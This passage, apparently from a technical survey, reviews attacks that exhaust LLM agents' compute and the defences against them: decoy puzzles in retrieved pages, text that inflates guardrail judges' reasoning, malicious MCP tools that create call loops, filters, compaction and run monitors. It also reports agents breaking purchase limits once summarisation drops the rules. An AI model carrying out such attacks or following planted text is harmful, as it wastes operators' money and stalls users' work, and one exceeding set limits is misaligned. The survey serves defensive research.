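similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

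Vectors pointing in the same direction score 1, and unrelated texts score much lower. The filter rejects the text if its highest score against the collection exceeds a threshold. Because the filter compares meaning, a reworded copy of a known attack can still score high.

A new kind of attack may have no close match among the stored attacks. Planted text is also hard to catch when it is on the same subject as the page around it, because a task written into an article about Mars has a vector close to those of other articles about Mars. The filter can also search for exact strings from stored attacks. This finds a known attack inside a long page, but the attacker can defeat it by changing a few words.

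The threshold is a compromise between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. Sivaroopan and colleagues chose theirs using 100 prompts and one type of attack on one model. They compared the value with the best F1 score to a more cautious one that flagged no benign prompts, and settled on 0.6 to protect legitimate users. But the sample was so small that, even if all 100 prompts had been benign, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3%.

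### Trimming and rewriting

A relevance filter keeps only the text that bears on the user's question. The host can split a page into chunks and keep those closest in meaning to the question, or it can have a language model extract the useful parts. Neither method needs a list of known attacks, but planted text that looks relevant can get through, and the filter can remove something the agent needs. In the OTora tests described above, the strictest relevance filter reduced the shopping agent's accuracy on benign tasks from 95% to 41%.

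In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites every retrieved text without trying to detect attacks, and the agent reads only the new version. This breaks attacks that depend on exact wording. A planted reasoning problem can still work, because its content consumes the agent's resources and a faithful paraphrase preserves that content.

### Decoy problems in retrieved pages

In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested these two defences against fluent attacks. Their attacker places a decoy, a self-contained reasoning problem such as a Sudoku, in a public page that an application will retrieve. Accompanying text leads the model to solve the problem without mentioning it in the answer, and the user still receives a correct reply.

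The attack has two versions. One uses a general template that the attacker can insert into any page. The other fits the decoy to the subject of a particular page, which makes it less conspicuous but adds fewer reasoning tokens. On five questions put to OpenAI's o1 model, hand-written general decoys increased reasoning tokens by a factor of 9.7 and tailored ones by a factor of 2.3. Automatic tuning raised these factors to 18.1 and 7.8.

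Larger tests used the general template. On 100 questions from SQuAD, which asks about short Wikipedia passages, the attack raised o1's average reasoning from 162 to 7,435 tokens, a factor of 46. FreshQA supplies whole Wikipedia articles with its questions, and there the average rose from 565 to 7,146 tokens, a factor of 13. The attack added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, but the factor is much larger on SQuAD because o1 normally needs so little reasoning to answer those questions. Accuracy on FreshQA was 91% without the attack and 95% with it.

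On MuSR, a set of stories that require deduction, such as murder mysteries, the largest increase was 12 times. The decoys in these stories affected DeepSeek-R1 much less than most models, with increases of no more than about two times. In the latest version of the paper, the abstract gives maximum factors of 13 for FreshQA and 17 for coding agents, but the conclusion gives 27 and 12.7.

On the attacked FreshQA questions, the newer models used more reasoning tokens than the older ones. GPT-5 used 3,610, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the $50 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues list for Fable 5, its reasoning costs about 20 cents per question.

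Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard also flagged none of the decoys. These guardrails are filters that screen text for harmful requests or attempts to take control of a model. A logic puzzle breaks no content policy and contains none of the odd strings that such products often look for. In initial tests that used altered images instead of text, reasoning rose by up to 2.7 times. A text-only filter would not inspect those images.

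### Why the verdict on the defences changed

An early version of *OVERTHINK* presented filtering as a promising defence and argued that a defender who knew about the attack could easily detect it. The latest version concludes that the common defences are "largely ineffective". The two versions tested the defences under different conditions. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens and the share of correct answers.

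| Condition | Early version: o1 on FreshQA | Latest version: MuSR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 751 tokens, 100% | 540 tokens, 60% |
| General decoy, no defence | 7,313 tokens, 100% | 3,710 tokens, 100% |
| General decoy, filtered | 576 tokens, 100% | 3,030 tokens, 0% |
| General decoy, paraphrased | 7,462 tokens, 100% | 250 tokens, 50% |
| Tailored decoy, filtered | 589 tokens, 100% | 450 tokens, 30% |
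| Tailored decoy, paraphrased | 563 tokens, 100% | 820 tokens, 40% |

In both versions, OpenAI's GPT-4o did the filtering. On FreshQA, it reduced articles of around 10,000 tokens to about 200 and removed the decoys. Answering the question took only a sentence or two of the article, so the filter had little necessary text to preserve. Kumar and colleagues add that o1 may have known some answers already, which would hide any damage the filter did. The figures without an attack come from only five questions.

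Almost any detail in a MuSR story may be a clue, so a filter can safely cut less. Filtering a story with a tailored decoy removed the extra reasoning but lowered accuracy from 60% to 30% (the paper's text says 40%). With the general decoy, the extra reasoning remained and every answer was wrong. The answers addressed only the decoy, not the user's question, so GPT-4o had probably kept the decoy and discarded the story. A user would notice this immediately, but would still have paid for a useless answer.

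The results for paraphrasing reversed between the two tests. In the early test, the paraphraser shortened the articles to between 1,000 and 1,400 tokens, yet the general decoy still kept o1's reasoning at about ten times its normal length. In the latest test, paraphrasing neutralised the general decoy, but the tailored one still lengthened reasoning by about half. It is hard to say why, because both the dataset and the defended model changed between the tests. A good result with a paraphraser on one task may not carry over to another.

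"Largely ineffective" fits the three guardrails, which stopped no attacks. It is too harsh for filtering and paraphrasing if the only aim is to save tokens, since three of the four combinations on MuSR removed most or all of the increase in token use. Their weakness was accuracy, but the evidence for this is unreliable. The model answered 60% of the murder-mystery questions correctly without an attack and 100% with one, although a decoy should not improve accuracy. The comparison also did not include filtered or paraphrased stories without a decoy, so we cannot tell how much the defences themselves reduce accuracy.

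Kumar and colleagues also suggest limiting the influence of retrieved text by setting the model's reasoning effort from the user's question alone. The attacker does not control the question, so cannot use it to raise the setting. This would reduce the damage but not prevent it. Under attack, o1 still used 4,940 reasoning tokens at low effort, about a third fewer than at medium effort.

### SHIELD's three stages

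SHIELD combines several of these filters and adds a judge, a second language model that checks whether the input is meant to exhaust computation. Because a judge can classify a request by its meaning, it can detect a fluent demand for endless work that a perplexity filter would pass.

A similarity search first compares each input with a store of known attacks. If the input passes, the second stage checks whether it contains any exact string from the closest matches, in case the attacker has wrapped a known attack in harmless text. The judge then assesses any input that passes both stages, using those matches as examples. Only inputs that the judge also accepts reach the target model.

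Agents update the defence after it misses an attack, without retraining any model. If an accepted input makes the target model generate far too much text, an updating agent tests parts of the input on an isolated copy of the model until it finds the smallest part that causes the excess, then adds that part to the store. If the attack is of a new type, the agent also writes a description of how to recognise it. Another agent then searches for better instructions for the judge by generating variants and keeping those that detect attacks best. On an attack called EOGen, this search raised the F1 score by about 30 percentage points.

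SHIELD therefore learns from an attack only after it has succeeded, and the benefit comes when someone repeats it. A benign hard task, meaning a legitimate task that needs an unusual amount of computation, can also set off the trigger because it produces long output. If the updating agent mistook such a task for an attack, SHIELD could reject similar requests from then on. The analysis also runs the target model repeatedly, so an attacker who keeps sending new variants can make the defence use more computation.

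Sivaroopan and colleagues compared SHIELD with the perplexity filter and with a harm filter, a language model that screens prompts without SHIELD's stored examples. The four attacks targeted Llama 2, a model from 2023. AutoDoS prompts are fully fluent, EOGen prompts mix fluent text with fragments, and prompts from the other two attacks consist of fragments.

| Attack | Perplexity filter, F1 | Harm filter, F1 | SHIELD, F1 |
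|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5% | 87.6% | 100% |
| EOGen | 95.8% | 81.3% | 95.3% |
| GCG-DoS | 96.1% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2% | 93.7% | 99.6% |

SHIELD's clearest advantage was on AutoDoS. On EOGen, the much simpler perplexity filter did slightly better. All four attacks are older than SHIELD, so they could not have been designed to evade it.

F1 scores also depend on how common attacks are in the test data. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign inputs has an F1 score of 97% if half the inputs are attacks. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the same filter's score drops to 16%, and about 91% of its alarms are false. A filter can therefore score well on a test set with many attacks but raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

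The similarity search takes 97 milliseconds, the string search 63 and the judge 1,600. Catching an attack before it reaches the judge makes the decision about ten times faster, but legitimate inputs have to pass every stage, which takes about 1.76 seconds each. An agent that screened 20 tool returns one after another would take about 35 seconds longer to finish.

SHIELD was tested on user prompts, so its results may not hold for tool returns. A user can rephrase a rejected prompt, but an agent may have no other source for the information in a rejected tool return. False alarms also add up over the many returns in a run, just as cut-off calls do under a reasoning cap.

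### Attacks on the judge

A judge that reads untrusted text is itself open to attacks that make it reason at length. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on guardrail models. Before an agent clicks a button or runs a command, the guardrail reads the proposed action and its context, reasons about the risks, and allows or blocks the action. The context may be the history of the run or only the current page, and either can include text from a poisoned page.

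Unrelated puzzles have little effect on a guardrail model, because its instructions confine it to assessing safety. OverThink's decoys lengthened the reasoning of a guardrail running on Claude 3.5 Haiku by a factor of only 1.15, and five other earlier attacks lengthened it by at most 1.20. Zhou and colleagues instead used text that resembles a safety analysis. The guardrail treats this text as part of its task and extends the assessment far beyond what the action requires. This attack lengthened reasoning on the same model by a factor of 27.7.

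An automatic search on one small open guardrail model produced the attack texts, which also worked on other models, including commercial ones. Across eight models and three benchmarks, the attack texts produced reasoning 13 to 63 times as long, in characters, as a harmless input of the same length did. The three commercial models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash) are small, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026.

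In a complete system of cooperating agents, one guardrail call under attack took 12 minutes, 148 times its normal duration, whereas the average delay for the same kind of attack was eight times normal. When several agents shared one guardrail, a single poisoned agent reduced the system's throughput by 23.3% and made the others wait about two minutes.

A coding agent can read the same poisoned text in many sessions, because the text stays in the project's files until someone removes it. A poisoned README file made the guardrail's reasoning 25.9 times as long on average. Zhou and colleagues project that the guardrail's total time for a task of about 15 actions would rise from 138 seconds to almost an hour.

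The attack texts also passed a widely used prompt-injection classifier, which put the probability that they were malicious below 0.1%. Zhou and colleagues argue that perplexity filters would fail because the text is fluent, which is also why such filters fail on AutoDoS.

They also claim that more capable guardrails reason for longer under attack because these models follow the planted structure more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In one test with a web agent, the same text multiplied the delay by 27.6 for GPT-4o mini and by 6.9 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A reasoning model also takes longer in normal operation, which lowers the factor.

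### Capping the judge

Sivaroopan and colleagues anticipated attacks on SHIELD's judge. The judge is separate from the target model and users don't read its output, so the operator can give it a very small token budget. If the judge reaches that limit, SHIELD can mark the input as suspicious and set it aside for inspection. They consider the wider problem of defending such judges against adaptive attackers unsolved.

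A token cap limits how many tokens the judge can use, but it may leave the host without a verdict. The host must then either allow the action unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Zhou and colleagues compared the two policies on ten online shopping tasks, using a 30-second time limit instead of a token cap.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Guardrail tokens per task | Checks that timed out |
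|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no limit imposed | 4 of 10 | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 5,644 | 34 |

The time limit cut the guardrail's token use by 82% to 92%, if the counts include the checks that timed out. The attacker still gained something whether the host allowed or blocked unchecked actions. When the host allowed them, the agent completed a purchase during which ten checks had timed out. Under the blocking policy, the host stopped 34 of 55 actions. With only ten tasks per condition, the differences in completed tasks could be due to chance.

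SHIELD's proposal amounts to failing closed, and how much this disrupts the run depends on what the judge examines. Some guardrails in *From Shield to Target* read the history of the run before each action, so poisoned text that stays in the history can stall one action after another. The guardrail in the shopping test reads only the current page and the proposed action, but it runs again for every action, so a poisoned page can stall each action the agent attempts there. A judge that examines each tool return separately, before it joins the history, would discard the poisoned return and let the run continue. An attacker who owns the page would then only get that page discarded, but one who has planted text in someone else's page, such as in a product review, could still deprive the agent of the honest content around it.

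Training can also keep a judge's output short. ShieldAgent, a guardrail for agents that operate desktop computers, runs three checks per action and has learned to write about 170 tokens for each. Zhou and colleagues increased its output 18-fold, but only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only place text on a page cannot do. They conclude that guardrails of this type resist planted text because their training keeps the output short. However, a short verdict leaves less room for reasoning about difficult cases, so this protection may weaken detection.

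### When a judge pays for itself

A judge uses tokens on every input and saves tokens only when it catches an attack. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the judge catches, S the tokens saved per caught attack and c the judge's tokens per input. Then the judge saves more than it uses if:

p × d × S > c

Suppose the judge uses 500 tokens per input, catches 95% of attacks and saves 50,000 tokens for each one it catches. It breaks even when p, the share of inputs that are attacks, is 500 ÷ (0.95 × 50,000), or about 1.05%. Below that rate, the judge uses more tokens than it saves.

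This calculation leaves out false stops, meaning legitimate runs that a defence cuts short. If the judge wrongly stops a share f of benign inputs and each mistake wastes L tokens, the condition becomes:

p × d × S > c + (1 − p) × f × L

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as in the first row.

| Assumption | Share of attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens per input, 50,000 saved per attack, no false stops | 1.05% |
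| Each of the judge's tokens costs a tenth as much as the agent's | 0.11% |
| 1% of benign inputs cause a false stop that wastes 20,000 tokens | 1.5% |
| A hard cap already limits the waste per attack to 20,000 tokens | 2.6% |
| The judge uses the equivalent of 2,500 tokens per input | 5.3% |
| Each attack wastes 7,000 tokens | 7.5% |

The last two rows are realistic for agents that read web pages. A judge has to read the page it assesses, and the FreshQA articles average about 11,000 tokens. If input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, reading one article costs as much as 2,200 output tokens, and a 300-token verdict brings the total to 2,500. The 7,000 wasted tokens are roughly what OverThink's decoys added on o1.

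The row with the hard cap shows that a judge can save less once the host limits what a run can waste. The judge may still be worth running if the same reading also detects other attacks, such as attempts to steal data.

Nobody has published the share of tool returns that carry resource-exhaustion attacks, but confirmed cases are scarce, so it is probably far below 1% for most agents. The rate could be much higher for a particular victim, because an attacker who controls a tool can poison everything it returns.

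An operator can reduce the judge's average token use by sending it only some inputs. If a lightweight filter forwards one input in ten, the judge uses an average of 50 tokens per input and the break-even share falls to about 0.11%, provided the filter forwards the attacks. However, the judge is most useful against fluent, on-topic attacks, which perplexity and similarity filters are least likely to forward.

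The host can instead choose which inputs to screen by their origin, since it can distinguish the user's own files from an unfamiliar website. An attacker cannot change a text's origin by writing more fluently. Screening only outside text takes less computation, but it misses attacks that arrive through a compromised tool that the host still trusts.

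## Controlling how much tool output stays in context

Text that passes the filters joins the history, which the host resends with every call. The host can therefore also save tokens by limiting how much of each tool return it keeps after the model first processes it.

### How one return is billed many times

Let P be the number of tokens in the initial prompt and T the size of each tool return. The first call reads P tokens, the second P + T and the third P + 2T, so call n reads P + (n − 1)T. Over N calls, this adds up to:

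total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

In a run of 20 calls, the model reads the first tool output 19 times, the second 18 times and so on, for a total of 190 readings. If P is 2,000 and T is 1,000, the run uses 230,000 tokens. If T is 5,000, it uses 990,000, although the tools returned only 95,000.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues use this formula in *Persistent Billable State*. The formula assumes returns of equal size and leaves out the model's own output, which also accumulates. When sizes differ, a large return adds more input tokens if it comes early, because the model processes it again in every later call. With 20 calls, a single 50,000-token return after the first call adds 950,000 tokens in total, the same as a 5,000-token return after each of the first 19 calls. An attacker who controls one early return can cause the same expense with 50,000 tokens of text instead of 95,000.

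Prompt caching lowers the price of rereading the same tokens. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) prices cached input at a tenth of the normal rate, which matches Anthropic's usual rate and OpenAI's largest discount. If every repeated token comes from the cache, the 990,000 tokens cost as much as 186,300 uncached ones. But the number of repeated tokens still grows with the square of the number of calls. Doubling the run to 40 calls roughly triples the bill, to the equivalent of 575,300 uncached tokens.

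The discount also depends on how much of the input the provider finds in its cache. Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran 20 sessions on each of two providers. At Mistral, 57.9% of the input came from the cache, which halved the cost. At Groq, the share was 2.0%, and the saving was under 1%.

### What attacked sessions cost

Zhang, Xia and colleagues estimated the cost of retained tool output by applying list prices, without cache discounts, to 69 attack sessions and nine benign ones. The most expensive of each kind were the $3.40 attack and the $0.025 benign session mentioned earlier. The median attack session cost $0.72, and 51 of the 69 cost more than $0.10. Attacks that returned large texts from the start averaged $1.43. Those that began with small returns and enlarged them later averaged $0.53, but a similar share cost more than $0.10 (17 of 19 sessions, compared with 14 of 16).

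Nine benign sessions are too few to show what normal work costs. None cost more than ten cents, but with a sample this small, the true share of benign sessions that do could be as high as 28%. In another experiment in the same paper, 24 longer legitimate workflows averaged about 11 cents under the more generous of two budgets.

The gap also narrows sharply when sessions are equally long. In a separate test in which attack and benign sessions all made four tool calls, attacks cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as benign sessions. Most of the gap in the larger comparison therefore probably comes from attacks that kept the agent running for many calls while retained text accumulated.

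### Six ways to retain less

The table compares six defences on the run of 20 calls that each return 5,000 tokens. The settings are illustrative, and the totals again exclude the model's own output.

| Method | Total input | Further model call | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 990,000 | No | Nothing |
| Size limit of 1,000 tokens per return | 230,000 | No | Everything after the cut |
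| Truncation to the latest 10,000 tokens | 225,000 | No | The early part of the run |
| Deletion of all returns except the latest | 135,000 | No | Details in older returns |
| Rule-made summaries of older returns, 200 tokens each | 169,200 | No | Facts the rules do not extract |
| Model-written summary of 500 tokens after every five returns | 329,500 | Yes | Facts the model leaves out |
| Structured handoff of 500 tokens after every five-call subtask | 329,500 | Yes, unless the subtask's last call writes it | Details outside the set headings |

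Of these methods, only a size limit acts before the model first reads the output, but the host cannot tell whether the cut removes padding or the answer. If the agent can ask for the next page, the limit may even increase the total number of tokens the model reads. Delivering the same 95,000 tokens in pieces of 1,000 takes 95 returns and 96 calls, and the model then reads 4.75 million tokens instead of 990,000. A size limit therefore works best with a limit on follow-up pages.

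Truncation drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds a set length. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) points out that the provider never bills a dropped token again, so the input per call is capped and total input grows only in proportion to the number of calls. But truncation removes the agent's earlier reasoning and actions along with the tool output, so the agent may repeat work it no longer has a record of.

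Deletion removes only old tool returns and leaves a short placeholder for each. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) estimate that tool output makes up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of a software-engineering agent, so deletion removes most of the history. They note that it slows context growth but does not stop it, since the model's own text remains. Deletion would therefore only partly limit an attack that makes the model write at length.

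In rule-based summaries, ordinary code copies chosen facts from each tool result, such as an order number, a date and a status. This works well for tools with predictable output, but the developer has to know in advance which facts will matter. An attacker can't make a fixed program copy extra fields but could pad one that it already copies, so each field needs a length limit. General-purpose text compressors are a poor substitute. *AGORA* (2026) explains that they discard the most predictable tokens, which in an agent's history include the ones that specify its actions.

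A model-written summary can keep facts that no rule covers, but the model has to read everything the summary will replace. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that the calls that generate summaries made up as much as 7.2% of a run's cost, partly because they can reuse little of the cache. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* puts the share at about 4% for a history of up to 128,000 tokens. Summaries can also prolong a run. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, they increased the average number of turns by 15%, and Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that the summaries hid signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to stop.

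A developer cannot rely on the prompt to keep summaries short. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that changing the prompt's wording had little effect on the length of the summaries. A hard cap on the summary call's output is more dependable, but it can cut the summary off partway.

A structured handoff is a summary with set headings. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the handoff instruction used by OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, which covers progress and decisions, constraints and user preferences, the remaining steps, and any critical data. If the host splits a task into subtasks, it can pass only the handoff from each subtask to the next, so the raw tool returns stay out of the next subtask's context.

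Errors in summaries and handoffs tend to last. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) observes that each summary is the agent's only record of the text it replaced and the source for the next summary. A fact omitted from one summary will therefore be missing from later ones unless the agent can fetch it again. *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting can also blur intermediate progress, failures and corrections.

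None of these methods limits the number of calls. Even with deletion, each further call in the example adds 7,000 tokens, so Zhang, Xia and colleagues control the history and also use four stopping rules.

### Comparing full history, deletion and compression

Zhang, Xia and colleagues also tested how much retained history adds to the cost and how much the agent needs that history. They ran 12 tasks on Groq and Mistral under three policies. The first kept every tool return in full. The second kept the latest return and replaced earlier ones with placeholders. The third, which the paper calls compression, replaced earlier returns with rule-generated summaries of facts.

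Each task came in two classes. In the first, every tool return repeated the facts gathered so far and added irrelevant material, so the agent did not need the earlier returns. In the second, each return contained a different record that the agent needed for its final answer. Of the 144 planned sessions, 143 produced complete cost data. The cost figures in the table come from the first class and the completion figures from the second.

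| Measure | Groq | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of full history compared with deletion | 22.3% | 35.9% |
| Extra cost of full history compared with compression | 21.2% | 30.0% |
| Tasks completed with compression, earlier records needed | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Tasks completed with deletion, earlier records needed | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

With full history, the agent also completed at least 10 of the 12 tasks that needed earlier records. On Mistral, deletion cost about 4% less per session than compression on these tasks. But the agent completed only a fifth as many tasks with deletion, so each completed task cost almost five times as much.

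Even with only 12 tasks, the difference between compression and deletion is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is 2% to 48% for two successes out of 12, and 52% to 98% for ten out of 12. The sample is too small to show whether compression works as well as keeping the full history.

The tasks also favoured compression. Deletion was bound to do badly when the answer required every earlier record, and a fact-extracting rule could easily pick out each record. An ordinary web page may not contain information that is so easy to extract.

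The percentages correspond to a median difference between policies of only $0.00008 to $0.00016 per session, and each session cost well under a tenth of a cent. According to the growth formula, the gap should be wider in longer runs with larger tool outputs, but this experiment didn't test them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues have not released their code or data, citing the risk of misuse, so other researchers cannot check the summaries or rerun the sessions.

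### Why deletion works for coding agents

Deletion has done much better in tests with coding agents. Lindenbauer and colleagues removed tool output older than the last ten turns as agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, deletion cut the average cost per problem from $1.29 to $0.61, and the agent solved 54.8% of the problems, compared with 53.4% with full history. Model-written summaries gave similar results, at $0.64 per problem and 53.8% solved.

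A coding agent can usually recover what the host has deleted from context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give the agent a lasting file system, a fixed goal and no further user input, so it can reread its own files. An agent that works through remote tools has to call them again, which gives an attacker who controls one of those tools another chance to send a long output.

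Refetching also uses tokens when there is no attacker. According to *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), agents used calls to recover task-state information that compression had removed. Restoring this information eliminated about half of the retrieval overhead. A host could therefore keep a short record of the task's state and delete the bulky output.

Satish and colleagues compared truncation, deletion and model-written summaries in nearly 35,000 benign runs with three open models. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had about the same success rate with deletion as with full history (53.7% and 53.0%), at 71% of the input cost. On Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, 11 of 12 methods lowered the same model's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points.

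The cost depended on caching as well as token counts. When the host changes old text, the provider can no longer reuse its cache for anything after the change and charges full price for that text. Deleting old output after every step reduced the input cost to 95% of the cost of keeping the full history, while waiting until the history reached a threshold reduced it to 71%. On Terminal-Bench, some methods used a third of the tokens but took 20% to 80% longer, mainly because they made extra calls and spent time on compression.

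### Compression under hostile input

The experiments above measured compression on material not designed to interfere with it, but an attacker who controls a tool's output also controls part of what a summarising model reads.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow standing rules after the session history is summarised. Seven models received rules early in a session, such as a limit on purchases, and later a request that would break them. No agent broke a rule when it had the full history, but after summarisation agents broke rules in 30% of runs. They never broke a rule that the summary had kept.

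Hostile text in the session did not raise this average at first. Filling the history with bulk material led to violations in 26% of runs, and text aimed at the summariser led to violations in 28%. Chen then tried several texts on each of three models and counted only the most effective one for each, and the agents broke rules in 65% to 100% of those runs. The first result is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave against an attacker who can experiment.

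Rules about spending are as vulnerable as the others. Summarisation raised violations of the purchase limit by 43 percentage points. If the host states a budget only in the conversation, summarisation can remove it, and the agent can then continue past the limit. A hard cap in the host's software still applies whatever the summary leaves out.

Chen's proposed defence keeps the rules outside the summary and reinserts them after each compression. This takes about 47 tokens and prevented all violations in the main tests. But text falsely attributed to the operator still caused violations in 17% of runs, and in 10% after Chen strengthened the wording. Placing rules in the system message, which many hosts don't compress, also prevented violations, but operators can't always put every rule there.

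Summarising can also obscure who wrote what. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) found that five coding agents that merged all messages into plain text before summarising recorded tool output as the user's instructions in 87% to 100% of attacks. Four agents that stored the source of each message as separate data never did. Dabirsiaghi works for the security company Pixee, and most of the tests used the agents' summarising components instead of the complete products.

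Neither Chen nor Dabirsiaghi measured the effect on cost. Long tool outputs could raise it by triggering compression more often. In the benign runs of Satish and colleagues, the larger tool outputs on Terminal-Bench caused about nine truncations per run, compared with fewer than two on SWE-bench Verified. If the host uses a model to compress the history, each truncation requires another model call. On Terminal-Bench, these calls took 28% to 46% of the time in solved runs.

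The host can reduce this exposure by deleting older tool output before the model writes a summary. The summariser then reads less text, and less of that text comes from outsiders. On SWE-bench Verified, deleting first raised the success rate of all three models by 8 to 10 percentage points compared with summarising everything. On Terminal-Bench the effect was uncertain, with changes between −1.7 and +6.7 points.

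## Monitoring a run and stopping it

Shorter outputs and histories reduce the number of tokens each call uses, but a malicious tool can still keep the agent making calls. A monitor is host software that measures a run's resource use and ends the run when a measurement crosses a threshold.

### Attacks that single-call limits miss

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In the attack, a malicious tool returns the correct result only after the agent has made a chain of calls and written long text in each.

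The attack was tested on six models with 464 simple requests that each needed one tool. The server capped each generation at 16,384 tokens, yet attacked runs averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens in total. The largest amplification factor was 658, for Mistral Large, which averaged 87 output tokens with the honest tool and 57,255 with the malicious one. The smallest was 66, for Seed-32B, which went from 1,298 tokens to 85,037. The average length of attacked runs varied by less than a factor of two across models, so most of the spread in amplification factors comes from differences in how much each model normally writes.

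Depending on the model and benchmark, the agent made the long chain of calls and still answered correctly on 76% to 96% of requests. With non-malicious tools, it succeeded on 84% to 100%.

The attack also slowed other work on the same hardware. While a model processes a request, the server keeps intermediate results for the text so far in graphics-card memory, in what is called the KV cache. The attack raised peak use of this cache from typically below 1% to between 35% and 74%. A harmless workload running alongside the attack slowed to about half its normal speed.

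Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested several defences. A perplexity filter failed because the malicious tool's text scored well within the range of legitimate tool descriptions. They also asked the model whether to abort suspicious behaviour, and had two guard models judge the full record of each run. Each method detected fewer than 3% of the attacks. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost, but most models still completed the task through the attacker's chain, using much of what the caps allowed.

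None of these detectors counted tokens. Since normal runs averaged at most 1,298 output tokens and attacked runs averaged at least 57,255, a simple counter could probably have separated most of them. The gap would be much smaller for agents that do longer work.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, one tool causes all the extra calls. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Overthinking Loops in Agents* that a loop can also arise among several tools that each look reasonable. They added 14 malicious tools to an agent's normal set. Each tool's text asks for a plausible next step, such as another check, and the steps eventually lead back to a tool the agent has already used.

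The loops that used the most tokens occurred in Qwen-Code, a coding assistant. The table shows averages over seven programming problems that every model could solve with the assistant's standard tools. The token counts include input and output.

| Model | Tokens with normal tools | Tokens with malicious tools added | Increase in tokens | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 times | 2.6 times |
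| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 times | 27.5 times |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 times | 9.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 times | 7.1 times |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 times | 10.4 times |

The experiment's limits affected these factors. A session could run for 1,000 turns, and some runs stopped only when their budget ran out, without producing an answer. Stricter limits would have lowered the factors, but Lee and colleagues did not test any.

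NoWait shortens reasoning by preventing the model from generating words such as "wait" and "alternatively". In a test on a simpler agent working on competition mathematics, the malicious tools increased DeepSeek-V3.2's token use 15.4-fold with NoWait and 9-fold without it. NoWait can shorten what the model writes in each step, but the loop increases the number of steps.

Earlier work used loops to make agents fail and did not measure the cost. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) made agents repeat an action until they reached their iteration limit. In 144 simulated cases, the failure rate rose from 15.3% to 59.4% for agents running on GPT-3.5-Turbo. With GPT-4, it rose from 9.1% to 32.1%. In these tests, the attacker's text was part of the user's request. The attack was much less effective when the text was in material that the agent fetched, causing failures in 20% of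 cases for an email agent and in none for an agent that analysed data files.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues also asked the model to check the instructions for signs of an attack. It recognised between 0% and 20% of the loop attacks, depending on how the question was worded and how much of the prompt it saw. The models tested are now several generations old, so current ones may do better. However, a host can detect the repetition in its own log of tool calls without recognising the instruction that caused it.

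### What the host can measure

The host can compute most of the following signals with ordinary code, because providers report token counts with each response and the host can log which tools the agent called and whether the calls failed. The table also lists harmless events that can produce the same signals.

| Signal | What an attack may do | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per call | Pad the input or prolong the reasoning | A long document or a hard problem |
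| Growth in input between calls | Return a very large text | The first full article or log file |
| Repeated calls | Lead the agent in a circle | Checking whether a slow job has finished |
| Consecutive errors | Make a tool fail repeatedly | A temporary outage |
| Money spent | Raise any part of the cost | A long task |
| Time or money without verified progress | Keep the agent busy with needless steps | Exploring an approach that fails |

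To detect repeated calls, the host can compute a short fingerprint from each call's tool name and arguments and compare it with those of recent calls. The coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) does this for the latest 20 calls and catches loops within three repetitions. Its developers added the check after seeing agents repeat the same call, such as reading a file that did not exist. The existing iteration limits were too coarse to catch this. The agent also ends a run after three consecutive failed attempts to recover from an error.

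Exact matching misses a loop whose arguments change each time, as in *Beyond Max Tokens*. A long cycle through many tools can also exceed the number of calls the host compares. Lee and colleagues found that malicious tools often increased token use more when the agent also had normal tools. They suspect that the ordinary calls in between made the repetition less regular and so harder to recognise.

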